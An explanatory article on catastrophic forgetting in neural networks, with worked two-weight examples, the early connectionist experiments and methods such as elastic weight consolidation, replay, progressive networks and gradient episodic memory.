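# Catastrophic forgetting and the training of recurrent networks as obstacles to AI capability

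## Where a neural network keeps what it has learned

Catastrophic forgetting and the difficulty of training recurrent networks are two long-known problems in machine learning. In catastrophic forgetting, a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Recurrent networks feed their own results back into themselves at each step, and the difficulty of training them makes them poor at learning connections between events that are far apart. Some researchers regard one or the other problem as a barrier to more capable AI. Both involve how a neural network stores information, which it can do in its weights, which change during training, or in a temporary state or context, which changes while the network runs.

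### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network consists of many small computing units, arranged in layers. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Its output then goes to units in the next layer. A trained network differs from an untrained one of the same design only in its weights and some added constants, called biases. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Each skill depends on a very large number of weights that also contribute to many other skills, so the network has no separate slot for each fact.

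Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the right output. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent uses this to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new examples, often millions of times.

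A network with one weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose its output is the weight times the input, and the right output for an input of 2 is 6, so the ideal weight is 3. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2, and the loss, measured as the squared error, is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, which is negative, so the loss falls as the weight rises. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8, which brings the output to 3.6 and the loss to 5.76. A second step brings the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07.

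In a network of many layers, a weight near the input affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation, the standard method for finding all the gradients, therefore starts at the loss and works backwards. At each layer it multiplies the signal by a factor that reflects how strongly that layer's output depends on its input. The signal that reaches an early weight has been multiplied by all the factors along the way.

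A language model's training examples are pieces of text, and its task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.82 if that probability was 0.44 and 2.53 if it was 0.08.

Computing the loss over an entire training collection before each step would take far too long, so each step uses a small batch instead. Developers shuffle their data so that each batch resembles the whole collection. Suppose a collection is 70 per cent English and 30 per cent French. A random batch of 1,000 passages will contain roughly 300 French ones, and the resulting step will be close to the one the full collection would have produced. If all the English came before the French, every step in the final 30 per cent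 of training would be calculated from the loss on French alone.

Shuffling implements the theoretical assumption that all examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The Stanford course notes *Continual Learning* describe this assumption as central to classical statistical learning, but one that real systems routinely violate. A model for medical diagnosis, for example, has to learn new variants of a disease without forgetting the old ones. In her lecture slides, *Continual Learning in Complex Environments*, Raia Hadsell of DeepMind likewise describes deep learning as optimised for large, static datasets. Researchers who study sequential learning therefore treat joint training, with all tasks available at once, as the upper bound for their methods, as the essay *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains.

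### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a state, which is a list of numbers, from each step to the next. At step t it computes the new state from the current input and the previous state, and then computes its output from the new state. Jurafsky and Martin write this as hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ) and yₜ = f(V hₜ). Here x is the input, h is the state, y is the output, U, W and V are tables of weights, and g and f are fixed functions. The weights stay the same at every step, and only the state changes. Suppose the state is a single number, U is 0.5, W is 1 and g is left out, so that the new state is half the old state plus the input. Starting from a state of 0, the inputs 8, 0, 0 give the states 8, 4, 2, so the third state still reflects the first input. In principle the state can hold information from the beginning of a text,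 but the list does not grow with the text, so information from the first page has to share space with information from the last line.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a separate vector, or list of numbers, for every token in its input, instead of passing a state from one token to the next. It revises these vectors layer by layer, mainly through an operation called attention. To revise a token's vector, a layer scores the relevance of that token and each earlier one, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes in information from those tokens in those proportions. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where the vector for "it" draws mainly on "chicken" and "road", the two things the word could refer to. Each vector then goes separately through a small ordinary network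 before the next layer. Large models stack from a dozen to a hundred or so of these layers, then use the last token's final vector to compute the probabilities for the next token.

The practical difference between the two designs appears in training, when the whole text is available in advance. A model needs the first 500 tokens to predict token 501, and training supplies the correct ones, so it doesn't have to wait for its own predictions. A transformer can take full advantage of this because its second-layer vector for position 500 depends on the first-layer vectors for positions 1 to 500, which are all ready once the first layer is done. The hardware can therefore compute every position of a layer together, as a few large matrix multiplications. A mask sets the share of all later tokens to zero, since predicting the next token would be trivial if the model could use that token. For a text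 of 4,096 tokens, a 96-layer model computes its layers in order, handling all 4,096 positions together in each layer.

A recurrent network also has the correct tokens, but it has to compute its states in order. State 500 requires state 499, which requires state 498, and so on back to the start, so the same text takes 4,096 consecutive steps. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, identifies this as the fundamental constraint on recurrent models. Processing many texts in parallel helps keep the hardware busy, but longer texts take more memory, so fewer of them fit at once.

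Transformers are fast, but attention compares each token with the others, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A full table of scores for 4,096 tokens has about 16.8 million entries, and a text twice as long needs four times as many. Transformers also lose their speed advantage when they generate text, because each new token depends on the one before it and the tokens have to be produced one by one.

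To avoid repeating work as it generates text, a transformer stores two vectors per layer for every token it has already processed. For GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers, this is about 2.4 million numbers per token. A transformer's temporary memory grows with the text, while a recurrent network's stays the same size. The context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, limits this growth. Jurafsky and Martin put the context windows of modern language models at hundreds of thousands of tokens or more.

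### From pretraining to a frozen model

Developers train a large language model in several stages, all of which change its weights. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text that, for Llama 3.1 405B, exceeded 15 trillion tokens. Most of a model's knowledge of the world and command of language comes from this stage. A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. One early model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, responded with a similar request about the theory of gravity.

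Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a narrower set of data. To make a model follow instructions, developers fine-tune it on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. The loss is the same as before, except that only the response tokens count towards it. A hospital or law firm might similarly fine-tune a model on the kind of documents it uses.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, usually without an example to copy. A scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training shifts the weights so that answers with a high reward become more probable. The reward may come from people's judgements about which of two answers is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether the result of a calculation is correct.

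These stages happen in sequence, and each has its own data. Shuffling keeps each batch representative of the current stage's data, but not of data from earlier stages unless the developers mix some of it back in. A model that starts a new stage after pretraining on trillions of tokens is therefore like the network in the earlier example that moved on to French after finishing English.

After the last stage, the developer releases a frozen model, meaning that its weights normally no longer change. Telling a chatbot that it did well has no effect on its weights. Users can easily get a different impression because many chat products remember things about them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, explains that this memory consists of notes in a separate database, which the system can consult when needed.

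The context does change during use. It consists of the user's messages, any documents or notes that the system adds, and the model's own output so far. A few solved examples in the context are often enough for a model to carry out a task it wasn't specifically trained for, an effect known as in-context learning. It is less clear how much of this is learning. Jurafsky and Martin think that such examples mostly convey the task and the form of the answer, and they point out that examples with wrong answers can still improve the results. In any case, the effect is temporary, because ordinary use of a frozen model doesn't move information from the context into the weights. The next conversation has to include the information again.

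A model can also add to its own context. A chain of thought is the text that a model generates while it works on a problem, before it gives its answer. For example, if a model is asked how many slices there are in two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8, it might first write that 2 × 16 is 32, then that 2 × 8 is 16, and then add the two. Each number becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the model can use the 32 and the 16 when it produces 48. Like the state in a recurrent network, the chain of thought carries intermediate results from one step to the next, but in words that a person can read. Modern models produce a chain of thought by default because their developers train them to.

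A network can hold information in its weights and in a state that changes at every step. New training overwrites what the weights already hold because nothing in the loss on the new data preserves it. Training a network to use its state requires sending the training signal back through every step, and it is hard to keep the signal from fading away or growing out of control over many steps.

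## Why learning a new task overwrites an old one

In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other digits, and then to add 2. They wanted to know whether such networks could model human memory, which copes with lessons that come one after another. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes the network, which had 28 input units, 50 units in a middle layer and 24 output units. Each of the two digits in a sum had its own 12 input units and switched on three neighbouring ones, so the patterns for 1 and 2 shared two active units. The last four input units marked the operation.

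McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts alone. After one pass through the twos it got 57 per cent of the ones right, and after two passes 30 per cent. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of research, reports that this fell to 20 per cent within five trials, 1 per cent after five more, and zero by trial 15.

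Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network to check this. They removed the sums that appeared in both sets, leaving 16 in each, and averaged the results over five runs. The number of ones sums the network got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos sums and to 2.8 after five passes.

People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but more slowly than networks do. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, and the network again lost the first list abruptly.

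Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested networks that had to reproduce each input pattern as their output. When he presented items one after another, as in a human memory experiment, the networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to tell studied items from new ones also either fell with more learning or rose and fell unevenly, whereas people get better at this the longer they study.

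These networks were tiny, but the problem persisted as networks grew. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn continually.

### How a step on one task changes the loss on another

Call the old task A and the new one B, and their losses L_A and L_B. A training step on B changes the weights by Δw = −η∇L_B, where η is the step size and ∇L_B is the gradient of B's loss. For a small step, the loss on A changes by approximately

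ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_A·∇L_B

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. The step on B also lowers the loss on A if the sum is positive, but raises it if the sum is negative, because the two tasks then need opposite changes to the weights that matter most.

A network that has just finished learning A is at a minimum of A's loss, where ∇L_A is zero. The expression above is then zero too, and what remains is the next term of the approximation:

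ΔL_A ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H_A Δw

The Hessian, H_A, is a matrix that describes how sharply A's loss curves as the weights move in each direction. At a minimum of A's loss, the Hessian term can't be negative, so a small training step on B will either leave A's loss unchanged or raise it. The increase is negligible in directions where A's loss is flat and larger where it curves sharply.

The curvature term grows with the square of the step size, so halving the step cuts the damage from the first step to a quarter. This only applies at the minimum. After one step the network has left the minimum, so ∇L_A and the first term are no longer zero. As long as B's gradient keeps pointing in roughly the same direction, that term adds to the damage at every step.

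### An example with two weights

Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. In task A, the input (1, 0) should give 1. In task B, the input (0.8, 0.6) should give 0. Training on A can change only the first weight, because the second input is zero, so the weights end at w = (1, 0).

The model's answer on B is now 0.8 instead of 0, so the gradient of B's squared error is 2 × 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.28, 0.96). With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.872, −0.096). The answer on A drops to 0.872, and its loss rises from 0 to 0.0164, entirely because of the curvature term. At the second step, A's gradient is (−0.256, 0) and B's is (1.024, 0.768), so the two tasks push the first weight in opposite directions. The gradient term now adds 0.0262 to A's loss and the curvature term adds 0.0105, so most of this increase comes from direct conflict between the tasks.

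Training on B stops when its answer reaches 0, at w = (0.36, −0.48).

| Stage | Weights | Answer on A (should be 1) | Answer on B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| After training on B | (0.36, −0.48) | 0.36 | 0 |
| A solution to both | (1, −1.33) | 1 | 0 |

Every step on B moves the weights along the same line, so a smaller step size only makes the model take longer to reach the same place. McCloskey and Cohen tried other learning rates, other numbers of middle units and extra training on the first list, but none of these changes solved the problem in their networks.

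The last row of the table shows that the model could solve both tasks. Any weights with 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0 solve B, and gradient descent stops at the nearest such point, which is 0.8 away from where it started. The point that also solves A is 1.33 away from the start. B's loss is the same at both points, so training on B does not move the weights to the farther one.

If B's input had been (0, 1), at a right angle to A's, and its correct answer 0.5, training on B would have changed only the second weight. The weights would have become (1, 0.5), and the answer on A would still be 1. Kortge (1990) notes in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks* that perpendicular inputs don't interfere in most networks with a single layer of weights, whatever the correct answers are.

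In a network with several layers, each layer's input is the activity of the layer before it, so overlap can arise at every level. The addition facts already overlapped heavily in the input. The sums 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 switch on the same units for the 5 and the plus sign, and they share two of the three units each uses for the first digit, yet they need different answers.

Kortge's own simulations show the effect of overlap. He trained ordinary networks on 15 random patterns, one after another, and saw much less forgetting than Ratcliff had. He suggests this was because his networks started from larger weights and their units had values centred on zero. Ratcliff's ranged from 0 to 1, which makes any two patterns more alike. Bigger networks forgot even less on the random patterns. Kortge then made all the patterns distorted copies of a single prototype, flipping each element with a probability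 of one in four. Extra size did not help with these correlated patterns, and a network with four times as many units in each layer forgot, if anything, slightly more than the small one.

### Stability and plasticity

Overlap can also help. If the right answer to B had been 0.8, the model would have produced it after training on A alone. With perpendicular inputs, training on A would not have helped with B. Shared weights let a network generalise from old cases to new ones, and French identifies these same shared weights as the root cause of catastrophic forgetting.

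A learning system has to respond to new input without disrupting what it has already learned. Researchers call this design problem the stability–plasticity dilemma. A network with all its weights fixed is stable but can't learn anything. A lookup table can add new items without disturbing the old ones because each has its own slot, but it can't answer a question it hasn't stored.

Much of the early work on forgetting was aimed at a compromise between generalisation and interference, usually by having only a few units respond to each input (sparse coding). A model called ALCOVE illustrates the trade-off. Each unit in its middle layer responds only to inputs within a certain distance of its own position. If the distance is large, many units respond to each input, and the model generalises, but new learning interferes with old. As the distance shrinks, the interference disappears and the model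 becomes close to a lookup table. French reports that sparse coding in general also makes networks worse at generalising and at telling inputs apart.

New learning may also overwrite old learning in animals. French describes experiments in which rats learned that food would come 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. The switch back to 40 seconds took them as long as the first switch had. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later change quickly between them. French considers complete overwriting a reasonable interpretation, and it is, but the slow return to the old interval shows only that any surviving memory did not help the rats relearn it faster.

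### What happens when tasks come round again

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, extend the two-weight case to any number of weights and tasks. They analyze a linear model that has more weights than any one task's data can determine and is trained on each task until the error is zero. They assume that a single set of weights can solve all the tasks. Under these conditions, training on a task always moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it, as in the example.

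Therefore, no such move can take the weights further from the joint solution. In the example, the weights are 1.33 away from (1, −1.33) after training on A and 1.07 away after training on B, even though the answer on A falls from 1 to 0.36. If training keeps alternating between A and B, the answer on A at the end of each round is 0.36, then 0.59, then 0.74. The remaining error shrinks by 36 per cent a round.

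Evron and colleagues measure forgetting as the average squared error over all the tasks seen so far. They call it catastrophic only if, in the worst case, it fails to approach zero as training continues. This is much stricter than the usual definition, under which the fall from 1 to 0.36 would qualify. They show that some sequences of tasks that never repeat cause as much forgetting as the measure allows, but that forgetting always approaches zero when a fixed set of tasks repeats, whether in a cycle or in random order.

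The order of the tasks strongly affects how fast forgetting shrinks as training continues. Let T be the number of tasks, d the number of weights and k the number of times the model has trained on a task. For three or more tasks in a fixed cycle, the worst-case forgetting is at most on the order of T²/√k or T²d/k, whichever is smaller, and it can be as large as roughly T²/k. In random order, the expected forgetting is at most on the order of d/k, however many tasks there are. With ten tasks, T² is 100, so random order gives a far better guarantee, even when the data for each task still arrive in one block.

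In this theory, forgetting also depends on how similar the two tasks are. Evron and colleagues find that after a single pass, forgetting is greatest at intermediate angles between the tasks. After many repetitions, the most forgetting remains when the tasks are nearly identical. The arithmetic for two tasks with one input each explains both results. For a joint solution of a given size, the error on A after one pass is proportional to cos θ × sin θ, where θ is the angle between the inputs. This is 0.5 at 45 degrees and only 0.17 at 10 degrees, because two nearly equal inputs with a joint solution of limited size must have nearly equal answers. Each further round multiplies the error by cos² θ, which halves it at 45 degrees but reduces it by only 3 per cent at 10 degrees. After ten rounds, the error is 0.001 at 45 degrees and still 0.13 at 10 degrees.

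Evron and colleagues point out that these results apply to very wide networks in a regime where training behaves almost linearly. In an ordinary deep network, however, training on B also changes the inner layers, so the angles between tasks shift during training. The results also assume that a joint solution exists, which rules out tasks that contradict each other, such as two lists that pair the same syllable with different adjectives and offer no cue to tell the lists apart.

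### What survives in the network

A network that gets an old task wrong may still retain some of what it learned about that task. Hetherington and Seidenberg tested for this by measuring how fast their network relearned. They trained it on the ones and then on the twos, after which it got only 12.5 per cent of the ones right. They then trained it on the ones again, mixed with the threes, which it had never seen. It got 86.3 per cent of the ones right after three passes and 97.5 per cent after five.

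Over the first five passes, the network did about as well on the threes as on the ones, so most of this early recovery may reflect how quickly a network that can already add learns any new set of sums. Better evidence that the old knowledge survived comes from the first 25 passes as a whole, over which the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. There was no such difference in a control run that trained a fresh network on both sets together. The network had therefore kept some knowledge of the ones, though less than the speed of its recovery suggests. French adds that later studies found cases where forgetting went deeper and relearning was not quick.

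Several more recent studies, summarised in the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, found that interference is strongest in the output layer, while earlier layers keep much of the information about old tasks. A common way to test this is to freeze the inner layers, train a new output layer on the old task, and measure how well the network performs on it. If it performs well, the inner layers must still separate the cases that the network needs to distinguish for the old task.

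The two-weight model shows how this can happen. Suppose that (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are the activity of an inner layer in response to two pictures, and the two weights are the output layer. Training on B has spoiled the answer on A, but the first picture still produces (1, 0) in the inner layer. Only the output weights have changed. A few examples of A would be enough to correct the answer on A, but training on those alone would make the answer on B worse.

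A new output layer can sometimes do well with features that have little to do with the old task, so the result should be compared with that of a network that never learned the task. The test also requires labelled examples of A, which may no longer be available. And for someone using the network, knowledge that the output layer can't use is effectively lost. The essay concludes that such findings don't resolve the problem but do suggest that it may not be fundamental. That seems fair, since repairing an output layer takes much less work than learning a task from scratch.

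### Losing the ability to learn

Long training on earlier tasks can also reduce a network's ability to learn new ones. This is called loss of plasticity, and it is just as serious as forgetting for a system that has to keep learning.

This can happen because of how units respond to their input. Many early networks used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns a unit's summed input into a number between 0 and 1. Backpropagation multiplies the training signal by the slope of this curve. The slope is 0.25 when the sum is 0 but only about 0.0066 when the sum is 5, so a unit whose sum has reached 5 through training receives a signal about 38 times weaker. Many modern networks use a function whose output and slope are both zero for every negative sum. If a unit's sum is negative for every input, gradient descent cannot adjust its incoming weights.

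Kortge mentions the same effect as an advantage. He explains that larger starting weights reduce forgetting because they push units into the flat parts of the curve, where later training hardly changes them. This also makes the network less able to learn new tasks. Kortge credits the suggestion to David Rumelhart, one of the developers of backpropagation.

Dohare and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem with a paper in Nature in 2024. They trained standard deep networks on long series of tasks, including one in which each task was to tell apart a different pair of image categories. The networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. Their proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, modifies ordinary training by continually resetting a small fraction of little-used units to new random values. This lets those units learn again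 while disturbing little of what the rest of the network has learned.

Other researchers doubt that the problem is that general. According to the essay on continual learning, two common techniques already reduce it substantially. Layer normalisation rescales the values within a layer to keep them in a moderate range. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, which counteracts the slow growth that can push units into the flat parts of their activation curves. Many networks use one or both for other reasons.

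Some researchers go further and argue that loss of plasticity is an artefact of experiments that switch abruptly from one task to the next, and that a network might stay plastic if its data changed gradually. This may well be right for a robot whose surroundings change a little each day, but it applies less to fine-tuning, where the switch is often abrupt.

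## Methods that protect earlier knowledge

In the two-weight model, the input (1, 0) should give 1 in task A and (0.8, 0.6) should give 0 in task B. The weights (1, −1.33) solve both tasks, but training on B does not reach them because B's loss contains no information about A. Some methods against forgetting supply this information by penalising changes to the weights that matter for A, and others by replaying A's examples during training on B. A developer can also give B its own weights, or constrain the gradients or outputs during training on B.

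### Penalties on changing important weights

Adding the curvature term ½ΔwᵀH_AΔw to B's loss would make training on B account for the damage to A. However, the Hessian H_A has an entry for every pair of weights, so it has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. The Fisher information matrix is closely related and easier to compute, but just as large. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) notes that many applications therefore keep only its diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

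Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known method of this kind, comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. While the network learns B, it minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − w*ᵢ)²

w* stands for the weights after training on A, Fᵢ is the importance of weight i for A, and λ sets how much A counts relative to B. Each term acts like a spring pulling a weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

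To find Fᵢ, one runs the trained model on A's inputs and takes the derivative of the log-probability of each possible output with respect to weight i. Fᵢ is the average of these squared derivatives, with each output counted in proportion to the probability the model gives it. Near a minimum, Fᵢ matches the curvature of A's loss but requires only first derivatives.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues justify the formula with Bayes' rule. Given A's data, each possible setting of the weights has some probability, and the resulting distribution is the right starting point for learning B. This distribution is far too complicated to store, so they replace it with a bell curve centred on w* and treat the weights as independent of one another.

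For squared error, Fᵢ in the two-weight model is twice the square of the input to weight i. Task A's input of (1, 0) gives F = (2, 0), so the penalty pulls the first weight toward its value after training on A and leaves the second free to change. For any positive λ, training on B ends with the second weight at −1.33 and both tasks solved.

The method does much worse if the tasks swap inputs, so that (0.8, 0.6) should give 1 in task A and (1, 0) should give 0 in task B. Training on A now gives the weights (0.8, 0.6), with F = (1.28, 0.72). B's gradient acts only on the first weight, so the second stays at 0.6. With λ = 1, the first settles at 0.31, where the gradients of the penalty and B's loss cancel. This leaves an error of 0.39 on A and 0.31 on B. Raising λ to 10 changes the errors to 0.09 on A and 0.69 on B, and lowering it to 0.1 changes them to 0.60 and 0.05.

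No value of λ leads to the joint solution, which is now (0, 1.67). Reaching it requires the second weight to rise as the first falls. These changes cancel out in the answer on A, but each one still adds to the penalty. The full matrix would avoid this because its off-diagonal entries record how the weights act together.

The first tests used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all the weights equally reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the second task. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors, whereas earlier methods had handled two at most.

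Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained an agent on ten Atari video games in turn. They capped the score for each game at 1, roughly human level, so the maximum total was 10. Agents with plain training never scored above 1 in total, while agents with the penalty learned to play several games. A separate replay buffer for each game they recognised and a few weights specific to each game also protected these agents from forgetting.

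Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original study in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and their results support the basic finding. They found much less forgetting on scrambled and rotated digits, but slightly slower learning of new tasks.

The original paper did not explain exactly how to compute F. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared the versions in use. Popular software libraries add up the gradients in a batch before squaring them, which can hide important weights. If a weight's derivatives on two examples are 3 and −3, their squares are both 9, but the square of their sum is 0.

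Van de Ven tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, split into five tasks of two categories each. Average accuracy was 84.9 per cent with the exact calculation, 83.4 per cent with the batch shortcut and 69.5 per cent with no penalty. The gain of about 15 points is substantial, although the network had a separate output layer for each task and was always told which one to use. The exact calculation on only 500 old examples per task reached 84.6 per cent and took almost no longer than the shortcut. The best value of λ on MNIST differed by orders of magnitude between versions of the calculation, so copying it from another paper is risky.

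Elastic weight consolidation stores the old weights and an importance value for each, so with the current weights included, it needs about three times the memory of the current weights alone. This need not grow with the number of tasks, because the quadratic penalties for several tasks can be added into a single one. But the combined penalty gets stronger with each task, so each new task can change the network less.

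### Replay

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed complementary learning systems theory to explain how the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting. In this theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, and the cortex learns from them slowly as they are replayed among other experiences. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, this idea has strongly influenced machine learning, especially reinforcement learning.

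In the simplest form of replay, the developer keeps some of A's examples and adds them to the batches for B. This restores part of the shuffling that sequential training lacks. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (1, 0) and each step follows the sum of the gradients for A and B, with a step size of 0.1. The answer on A drops to 0.71 after six steps, because A's gradient is zero at the start and grows only as the error on A grows. By step 50, the answer on A has recovered to 0.95 and the answer on B has fallen to 0.05. Both continue towards the correct values.

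Replay in separate blocks is less effective. Each round still ends at the nearest solution to B, so the answer on A is only 0.59 after the second round.

Replay also works in the swapped case, because a stored example of A specifies what the weights must do together. The separate importance values cannot record this joint requirement.

The main drawback of replay is the storage it requires. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the amount of stored and replayed data grows with each task. Some data, such as medical records, may also be too private to keep. Instead of keeping the original data, the developer can train a second network to generate examples that resemble it. But the generator also has to learn new tasks without forgetting the old ones, and its mistakes end up in the training data.

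A small store may also represent an old task poorly. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, argued that training directly on a few stored examples leads the network to overfit them, learning their peculiarities instead of the general task. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, list later experiments for and against this claim.

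*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) also gives a theoretical reason to return to old tasks. The learner in the paper's model can draw unlimited examples from each task but has limited memory to carry forward. If it goes through the tasks only once, the memory it needs can grow in proportion to their number, even when a single rule fits them all. Further passes sharply reduce the memory needed. For 100 tasks and an allowed error of 1 per cent, the factor that depends on these two numbers is about 10,000 for one pass, 100 for four passes and 10 for eight, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

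Chen and colleagues suggest that replay may be the most promising approach. But their learner can draw fresh examples whenever a task returns, whereas a replay buffer contains only examples the developer kept.

### Separate parameters for each task

One way to prevent forgetting is to freeze the weights learned on earlier tasks. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) add a new network, called a column, for each task. After the first task, they freeze the first column and train a second one. Each layer of the second column receives the output of the layer below it in both columns, so the network can reuse what it learned on the first task. Because the first column is frozen and receives nothing from the second, its answers on the first task stay exactly the same.

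The extra links make the network grow quickly. If the columns are equally wide and the links are simple, each layer of the tenth column has one block of weights for its own input and nine for the inputs from earlier columns. Ten columns have 55 such blocks per layer, compared with ten for ten separate networks. Rusu and colleagues found that the later columns used only a fraction of their new capacity and suggested removing the unused part.

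They tested how well the columns helped with new games, setting the score of a network trained on the new game alone at 100. On a set of Atari games, fine-tuning an entire earlier network averaged 133, while progressive networks averaged 132 with two columns and 141 with four. On three-dimensional mazes, two columns averaged 491 and fine-tuning 235, but the medians were 115 and 112, so a few mazes account for most of the difference. Progressive networks learned new games about as well as fine-tuned networks, without losing the old ones.

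PackNet, introduced by Mallya and Lazebnik in 2018, fits several tasks into a network of fixed size. After training on a task, it removes the least important weights, then retrains the rest and freezes them. Training on the next task can change the removed weights but not the frozen ones, which the network still uses. The developer stores a mask for each task, recording which weights belong to it. The number of tasks is limited because each one uses up free weights. If every task kept half of the weights still free, less than 1 per cent of the network would be free after seven tasks.

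Developers often use low-rank adapters for large models. They freeze a table of weights, W, and learn a correction to it, PQ, which is the product of two much smaller tables. A table of 12,288 by 12,288 has about 151 million weights. If P has eight columns and Q has eight rows, together they have about 197,000 weights, or 0.13 per cent as many. Each task can have its own small adapter, and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

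Restricting an adapter to eight columns and rows also limits the changes it can make. An adapter can still damage old skills while it is in use. In the two-weight model, a correction of (−0.64, −0.48) to the weights (1, 0) solves B, but while the correction is switched on, the answer on A is 0.36, the same as after ordinary training. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) therefore combines small sets of trainable weights with penalties like those of elastic weight consolidation.

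Methods that use separate weights for different tasks have to choose the right weights for each input. This is easy if the user identifies the task, but otherwise the system has to infer it. The Atari agent of Kirkpatrick and colleagues did this by learning a statistical model of each game's appearance, and telling it the correct game improved its results only modestly. But Atari games look very different from one another, and a request to a language model may involve several skills at once. If two tasks require different answers to the same input, as when two lists pair the same word with different words, the system needs another cue to choose between them.

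### Limits on gradients and outputs

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory stores some examples from every earlier task. At each step of training on a new task B, it uses the stored examples from an earlier task A to compute A's gradient. If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, the step would raise A's loss, so the method replaces B's gradient with the nearest one whose dot product with A's gradient is zero or positive. When there are many earlier tasks, the new gradient must meet this condition for each of them.

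At the start of the two-weight example, A's gradient is zero, so the method leaves the first step unchanged. With a step size of 0.1, that step lowers the answer on A to 0.87. The two gradients then conflict, and the method removes the conflicting part of B's, so only the second weight changes from then on and the answer on A stays at 0.87 until training ends. A step size of 0.01 would leave it at 0.99. Smaller steps therefore reduce forgetting with this method, whereas in ordinary training they only delay the same result.

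Orthogonal gradient descent is stricter. It stores the directions in weight space that affect the old answers and removes them from every new gradient, including the first. In this example, it removes all changes to the first weight, so training goes straight to (1, −1.33).

| Method | Answers on A and B (should be 1 and 0) | Answers with the inputs swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Training on B alone | 0.36 and 0 | 0.36 and 0 |
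| Elastic weight consolidation, λ = 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.61 and 0.31 |
| Gradient episodic memory, step size 0.1 | 0.87 and 0 | 0.87 and 0 |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The swap affects neither gradient method, because a gradient records which combination of weights matters. But each independent direction that orthogonal gradient descent protects leaves one fewer for learning new tasks. In the two-weight model, tasks A and B use up both directions. In a deep network, the stored directions also become outdated as the inner layers change.

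Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested gradient episodic memory on 20 tasks, each with digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, its average accuracy was 86 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for elastic weight consolidation and 53 per cent for plain training. With five passes per task, gradient episodic memory reached 89 per cent, the same as training on shuffled data, while elastic weight consolidation rose to 61 per cent and plain training fell to 43 per cent.

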